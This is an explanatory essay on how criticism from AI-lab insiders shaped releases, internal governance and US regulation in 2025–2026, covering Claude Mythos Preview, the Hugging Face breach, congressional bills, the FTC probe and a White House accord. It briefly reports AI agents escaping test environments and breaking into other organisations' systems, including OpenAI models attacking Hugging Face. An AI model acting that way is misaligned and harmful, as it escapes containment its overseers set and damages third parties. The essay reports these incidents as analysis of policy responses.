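Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, who helped write the 2019 announcement, accused the company in March 2025 of rewriting history. He wrote on X that none of its caution had depended on expecting a sudden jump, and that GPT-2's release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment. He was more concerned about future models. To him, the new account seemed to set up "a burden of proof", under which people would need "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before acting and would otherwise "just keep shipping".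 He called this "a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI systems".

The 2019 announcement mostly supports Brundage. It discusses fake news, spam and impersonation, and nothing in it suggests that OpenAI expected a sudden jump. He slightly overstated the consistency, since OpenAI adopted staged release only after three months of criticism. His point about the burden of proof is a fair response to the passage on GPT-2. But elsewhere in the document, most of which Brundage praised, OpenAI wrote that it is best to act before risks fully materialise and that some future models may be too risky to release normally.

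thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, argued that if AI improves exponentially, people who respond only to the effects they can already see will respond too late. If the possible harm doubled every six months, for example, a law that took two years to write would face a problem 16 times as large as the one that prompted it.

### The decision to withhold Claude Mythos Preview

Amodei also co-wrote the GPT-2 announcement. In April 2026 his company, Anthropic, held back a model too, with much better evidence of danger. The model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Through *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic gave it to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, for cybersecurity use only. According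 to the University of Maryland, Anthropic wanted defenders to get ahead before less responsible actors had similar models.

In *Claude Mythos*, thezvi points out that OpenAI did not know in 2019 what GPT-2 might do and acted on a general principle of caution. Anthropic, by contrast, could point to thousands of serious flaws that its model had already found. This evidence would meet even the standard of proof that worried Brundage. Willison, a software developer who did not get access, found the risks credible and thought extra time for trusted teams was "a reasonable trade-off".

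The public soon got a similar model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, according to mythos.one, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview. *Behold Mythos!* describes Fable 5 as a public version with extra precautions, while Claude Mythos 5 initially went only to selected partners. OpenAI had taken about nine months to release all of GPT-2. But OpenAI could not undo that release, because anyone could download the model, whereas Anthropic can still change or withdraw a model that runs on servers it controls.

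Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview is some evidence that a leading developer can afford to hold a model back. Anthropic gave up sales to the general public and committed up to $100 million in free usage for its partners and other participants. But it also won the attention of some of the world's largest companies, and it kept using the model itself. Staff had had access to an early version since 24 February, after a 24-hour safety review of a kind Anthropic had never required before. Withholding the model gave defenders time to repair their software, but it did not necessarily slow the race to build the next one.

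The decision was also voluntary. Anthropic said in the system card that its safety policy had not required it to withhold the model, and it judged the risk of catastrophe to be low. A competitor with a similar policy could have sold an equally capable model to anyone.

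## Effects on reputation, internal governance and regulators

A developer may change its plans soon after someone criticizes them, but for an entirely different reason. Three questions help to tell influence from coincidence:

- Did the developer or official cite the criticism?
- Did the change come before or after another event that could explain it, such as the Hugging Face breach of July 2026?
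- Would the change probably have come anyway?

A company that credits a critic for a change admits a fault, so its silence is weak evidence that the criticism had no effect. Politicians have a reason to cite a warning that millions of voters have just read, whether or not it influenced them. Criticism can be ruled out as the cause of a change that came before it, but timing alone can't show that it caused a later one. Judging whether a change would have happened anyway is always partly a guess, and the guess is most reliable when someone had written down a plan before the criticism.

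| Critic | Decision attacked | Effect on the release | Internal change | Official action | Evidence that criticism was the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helen Toner, 2023 | Launch of ChatGPT | None | Altman tried to remove her; the board dismissed him, and three of the four directors responsible later left it | None traced to the paper | Weak: directors were already discussing his dismissal |
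| Jan Leike, Daniel Kokotajlo and others, 2024 | Hurried tests of GPT-4o; neglect of safety research; exit agreements | None | OpenAI changed its exit agreements and created a safety committee | Three letters from members of Congress | Strong for the agreements and letters, moderate for the committee |
| Rival researchers and watchdogs, 2025–2026 | Late or missing safety reports | None; Google and xAI published theirs late | None shown | SB 53 now sets a deadline | Weak: Google had already promised a report |
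| Steven Adler and OpenAI staff, advisers and investors, 2025–2026 | Erotica in ChatGPT | OpenAI shelved it before launch | None known | None traced | Moderate for the insiders and investors, weak for Adler's essay |
| Zoë Hitzig, 2026 | Advertising in ChatGPT | None | None known | None traced | No effect to explain |
| Ryan Greenblatt and others, 2026 | Design of GPT-6 Astra | None | OpenAI explained the design and promised to limit scaling if monitoring failed | None traced | Strong for the explanation, weak for the promise |
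| OpenAI's researchers, 2026 | Planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI cancelled it | More work on the underlying model | None | Strong: OpenAI cited the faults they found |
| Jacob Coxon and David Robinson, 2026 | The race between developers; trial and error | None known | Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit evaluators | Politicians cited experts' warnings | Moderate for Coxon, but the summer's incidents came first |
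| Paul Christiano, 2026 | The industry's pace | None known | OpenAI gave him a board seat | The states had required another independent director | Weak: OpenAI had to fill the seat anyway |

The researchers who objected to GPT-6.1 Astra did so privately, so that case is useful here mainly as a comparison. Among the public criticism, the evidence of an effect is strongest for the reports on OpenAI's exit agreements. OpenAI had known about the equity clause for a month without removing it, but it acted within a week of the reports, and no other incident explains the timing.

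### How far the warnings travelled

Leike's May 2024 post about "shiny products" drew 6.1 million views, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Mrinank Sharma's warning on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 had about 1 million views after two days. Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and Forlini reported over 150 million views two days after Coxon resigned. The number of people reached was probably smaller, because X can count the same person more than once.

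Seniority does not explain these figures. Leike had co-led a research team at OpenAI and Sharma had led one at Anthropic, whereas Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months. Lichtenberg counts at least four earlier times since 2023 when more senior people had said much the same thing.

He thinks the public had become more receptive, largely because of a backlash against data centres. Opinion turned against them in February and March 2026. By September, 64% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey did not think building them rapidly was a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity prices. People who already resent the industry may be quicker to share a warning about it.

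This is plausible but incomplete. Electricity bills have little to do with extinction, and Sharma's warning got only a modest response even though it came just as opinion was turning. Between his resignation and Coxon's, models from both OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems. The developers' leaders had also become more alarmed. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) notes that Altman and other OpenAI leaders had warned about an uncontrollable phase of AI only days before Coxon's post. On the day he posted, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved a famous problem about the equations of fluid motion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026). Coxon's claim that AI would soon "revolutionize any field overnight" sounded less far-fetched than it would have in 2024.

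Public support from colleagues also helped Coxon. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks backed him, and Joe Benton, another safety researcher at Anthropic, called his account "broadly accurate". Leike and Sharma had no such open support from colleagues who were staying at their companies.

### Availability cascades

A warning can also gain support through repetition, a process that the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999). People tend to judge a danger by how easily they can call it to mind. When someone expresses a fear publicly, others can recall it more easily, so it seems more plausible to them. Some of them repeat it, which makes it more plausible still. Some people join in because they take other people's apparent beliefs as evidence, and others because they want approval or fear the consequences of disagreeing.

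A large crowd's belief in a warning may add little to the evidence for it. Suppose people decide one after another whether to believe a warning. Each sees what the earlier people decided and has a private hunch that is right two times in three, but no other evidence. The first two follow their own hunches, and both believe the warning. A third person who privately doubts it can still reasonably believe it, because two hunches favour it and only one opposes it. The fourth person learns nothing from the third's decision, because the third would have believed the warning whatever their own hunch. Everyone afterwards is in the same position. When the first two agree, they are wrong one time in five, and that error rate stays the same even if millions follow them.

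A hundred million views don't show how many people thought Coxon was right. His colleagues' public agreement is better evidence that he was, because they know the technology and could have kept quiet. But three safety researchers at one company have probably read the same studies and discussed them with each other, so their agreement is weaker evidence than that of three experts who reached the same view separately.

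Kuran and Sunstein also wrote about activists who try to start such cascades. The publicity help that Coxon reportedly received would be an example. But a cascade can spread a true warning as well as a false one, and Kuran and Sunstein accept that these campaigns sometimes benefit society. To limit the harm from the others, they proposed giving civil servants more protection from sudden public demands and creating a scientific database that anyone could consult.

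Some opponents thought the warnings were spreading harmful alarm. CBS News reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to Trump, said caution was warranted but the warnings were "becoming a panic", and that AI companies should manage any safety risks themselves. Jensen Huang of Nvidia dismissed "doomsday narratives". Trump called the danger a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

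Sacks had a point about how quickly the alarm spread. Coxon had published no new experiment, so a sensible estimate of the risk should not have changed much overnight because of him. The charge of panic is much weaker against people who were reacting to the break-ins, which had happened regardless of the publicity. Trump's question partly undermines his own conclusion, because executives are more believable when they ask for rules that would ruin them than when they ask for favours. His suspicion makes more sense if the executives expect the rules to hurt smaller competitors more than their own companies.

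### Customers, investors and public opinion

The warnings have had no obvious effect on sales. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, compared with just over 800 million for ChatGPT in October 2025. Fortune, citing a securities filing, reported that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. More than 1,900 customers had each paid Anthropic at least $1 million over the previous year, nearly twice as many as in April, according to Asianet Newsable's *US FTC Escalates AI Safety Investigation, Demands Testimony From Anthropic Executives*.

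Anthropic's quarter-on-quarter sales growth slowed from about 144% to about 47%, but Coxon resigned only three weeks before the third quarter ended, so he can hardly have caused much of the change. Sales are also a poor measure of whether people trust a company. Businesses choose a programming tool mostly by whether it works, and even customers who believe Coxon may keep using Claude, because no single customer can lower the risk of a catastrophe by cancelling a subscription.

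Investors had mixed views of the warnings. In Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, one Anthropic investor calls the company's own warnings credible, while others reportedly wanted Dario Amodei to talk less about doom. After Coxon left, small investors on the platform Stocktwits were still "extremely bullish" about Anthropic and "bearish" about OpenAI, Asianet Newsable reports. Their enthusiasm for a share sale is weak evidence of trust in Anthropic's safety work, but it suggests that the resignation had not led investors to shun the company.

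The public was uneasy about AI before either event. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites an early 2026 Annenberg Public Policy Center survey in which 65% of Americans, and 53% of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* cites a later AP-NORC poll in which 64% of American adults thought AI was developing "too fast" and eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

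The pollsters asked different questions, so their results cannot show whether opinion shifted over the summer. The polls also asked about AI and the government, not about trust in OpenAI or Anthropic. A company could benefit from general distrust if people thought it was more careful than its rivals.

Recruitment would probably show more about reputation among researchers, who understand the criticism and can choose between several employers. Coxon had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic because he thought it was more open about safety. But individual moves don't show how many people changed jobs for that reason, and developers don't publish how many candidates turn them down over safety.

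### Changes of rules, people and releases

Inside the companies, the most common response to criticism has been to add or revise a rule. OpenAI stopped forbidding former employees to criticize it, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have written terms for outside evaluators. These changes were a fairly small burden on the companies at first because they did not delay a product.

By May 2026, the safety committee that OpenAI created in 2024 had formally asked for two releases to be delayed. If OpenAI's 2024 critics helped bring about the committee, they may have indirectly delayed two models that did not exist when they spoke. The connection is uncertain because OpenAI did not credit them with the committee's creation.

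Personnel changes have removed critics more often than they have promoted them, with Christiano's appointment the main exception. Toner lost her board seat, and OpenAI broke up the team Leike had led. It also dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, who had opposed the erotica plan, and Tomek Korbak, who had said publicly that he was worried about monitoring. The company gave other reasons for both dismissals, and those reasons may be true.

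Criticism has rarely stopped a release. OpenAI shelved erotica in ChatGPT and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, but in both cases its own people had objected before launch. Public criticism did not stop the release of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's advertisements or GPT-6 Astra. Outsiders usually learn about a product after the company has built it and told customers to expect it, when changing plans is hardest.

The incidents of 2026 had a more visible effect on the pace of work. OpenAI slowed its work on GPT-6 Astra in August, a month before Coxon's post, citing the model's cybersecurity abilities. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the Hugging Face breach had started a broader change in how the developers thought about scaling safely. Dan Shipper, who runs the media and software company Every, said OpenAI's researchers were worried because the problem was apparently more widespread and longer-lasting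 than they had first thought.

Accidents and criticism from insiders overlap as causes, because somebody inside the company has to notice an accident, decide that it matters and persuade executives to stop work. Much of this criticism never becomes public.

### The White House before the breach

The US government's most forceful intervention in a release came in June 2026, before the Hugging Face breach. An executive order that month called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models for up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October, Lawfare, which covers national security law, described the result as a licensing system in practice, although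 the executive order disclaimed any licensing requirement.

None of the public critics achieved as much. The July incidents and the September resignations came after these steps, so they can't explain them. The abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, are a more plausible reason, but that is a guess. According to The Information, the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework in early November.

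Officials intervened against Anthropic, the developer that Toner and her co-authors had praised for its restraint. The officials had their own view of the danger, and the company's reputation for caution evidently did not protect it.

### Bills in Congress

Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote that the cybersecurity abilities of Mythos had motivated her to support the Great American AI Act, according to LawAI, a legal research organisation. She and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, published the 269-page draft on 4 June. They later split it up, and on 23 July its rules for the most powerful models became the FRONTIER Act.

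*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) came out two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face breach. In it, co-sponsor Erin Houchin cites the breach as the kind of incident that should not "stay behind closed doors". None of the six sponsors mentions a current or former employee of a developer in their statements. The breach made the bill more urgent, but its sponsors had already been working on it for months.

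Insiders' criticism is most clearly linked to a smaller bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which Representatives George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan introduced in August. Whitesides' office says in *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI* that the bill "responds directly" to the July letter by developers' employees. It would direct the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to track how far AI systems can carry out AI research on their own. Evaluators could ask developers how much of that work takes place without human review.

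Even here the causes overlap, since Whitesides also cited the breach. The bill would measure the pace of frontier AI development, which is only part of what the employees wanted, since they had asked for tools to slow it down.

On 3 September, Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar announced a plan for legislation to ban superintelligence and pause AI development. This was five days before Coxon resigned, so Coxon's post did not prompt the plan, although Sanders wrote after the post that he would soon introduce the legislation. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls him the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban.

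Under the plan, a new cabinet-level agency would have to set safety rules before advanced development could resume, and people who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, gives two main reasons for the plan: the summer's incidents and the companies' failure to act on their earlier promises to pause. The proposal did not depend on Coxon, though he brought it more attention.

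Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, called the risk "scary as hell" within about two days of Coxon's post, Lichtenberg reports. This reaction is more surprising than Sanders's, and Coxon probably prompted it. It is less clear that he prompted any legislation. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on 10 September, two days after the post, that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill the following week. Work on the bill had very likely begun before the post. A week after the post, WLRN listed a "revived" safety bill from Cruz, the Senate's Republican leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, which also suggests an earlier start.

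By early December, Congress had three main proposals for regulating frontier models. The table adds the sponsors' reasons to the comparison in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act, draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
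| Power over releases | Government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards | Developers need approval before release | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block them |
| Sponsors' documented reasons | Mythos, then the July breach | Warnings from experts and executives; rogue agents | The incidents and experts' warnings |

Senator Adam Schiff, who wrote the MONITOR Act, gave insiders more credit than most. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), published five days after Coxon resigned, he wrote of experts and industry executives that "we must heed their call". He also said he had heard about the threat to humanity for years, so the September warnings may have affected when he acted more than what he believed.

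The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act were less specific. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Don Beyer, a Democrat, cited "recent AI incidents and the growing chorus of warnings from experts", only some of whom work for developers. Jacobs pointed to models breaking out of test environments.

Insiders may have influenced the content of the bills more than the decision to write them. Schiff described independent monitors inside AI companies as one of the most promising suggestions, the day after Amodei promised to admit some. The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI limit how quickly a developer's models gain new abilities, which is close to the pacing employees requested in July. Legislators can see from a breach that something is wrong, but not which rule would prevent the next one, and people who have worked on the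 systems can suggest one.

None of the three proposals is law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) quotes Obernolte calling the process "frustratingly slow", and House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that Congress could not rush AI legislation. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, when the models it covers could be several generations old.

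The midterm elections may matter more to these bills than any resignation. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, and that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. The question combined fears about AI with anger about data centres, so it does not show how many voters cared about unsafe releases. Bills that do not pass before the new Congress meets in January will have to be reintroduced.

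### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. In mid-October it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, and it later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Asianet Newsable reports that the FTC also demanded promotional material so it can compare what the companies told customers with what they knew.

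An FTC official attributed the investigation to concerns that the commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, already had about the companies and that the Hugging Face breach made more urgent, according to CNA's *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) adds that the investigation had reportedly been under way for months, so it probably began before Coxon and Robinson resigned.

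Ferguson also rejected the way many insiders describe the danger, saying he would resist the idea that AI agents "break loose" with "wills and desires of their own", according to The Straits Times' *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable*. In his view, audit records showed that the systems had followed instructions, and the developers who gave those instructions should be liable for any harm.

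Ferguson is right that calling an agent "rogue" can make a company's carelessness sound like bad luck. But OpenAI did not instruct its models to attack Hugging Face. It gave them a test and an environment that failed to contain them, and a developer can be responsible for an outcome it never requested. Ferguson disagrees with the critics, but that has not made him gentler with the companies. Officials who think a loss of control is science fiction can still punish a firm for negligence or misleading advertising.

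Several state attorneys general have made more direct use of insiders, and Florida's lawsuit quotes a number of them. The FTC also planned to seek information from the evaluator METR, according to CNA. An investigator with legal powers may be able to obtain findings that METR's agreements with developers prevent it from publishing.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump, who had called the danger a hoax two weeks earlier. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. Hashim and colleagues report that in December the administration gave the companies until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. According to Reuters, they must also form internal safety teams by then, and minimum standards for internal controls are due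 by 31 January 2027.

The Accord had several possible causes close together in time: the summer's break-ins, Coxon's resignation, Amodei's call for a slower pace and outside evaluation, and the approaching elections, which were five weeks away. Trump did not publicly credit the critics. The executives' proposals probably influenced the terms more directly than Coxon did, since the companies agreed to something close to what Amodei and Altman had already offered.

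Trump called the Accord "morally binding". Schiff replied that the "self-policing moral authority argument" was not sufficient because the companies faced too strong a profit motive and too much competition, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. The Accord is voluntary, so a company that misses the auditor deadline would mainly risk embarrassment. Missing the deadline might also give the FTC a case, since breaking a public promise can be a deceptive practice.
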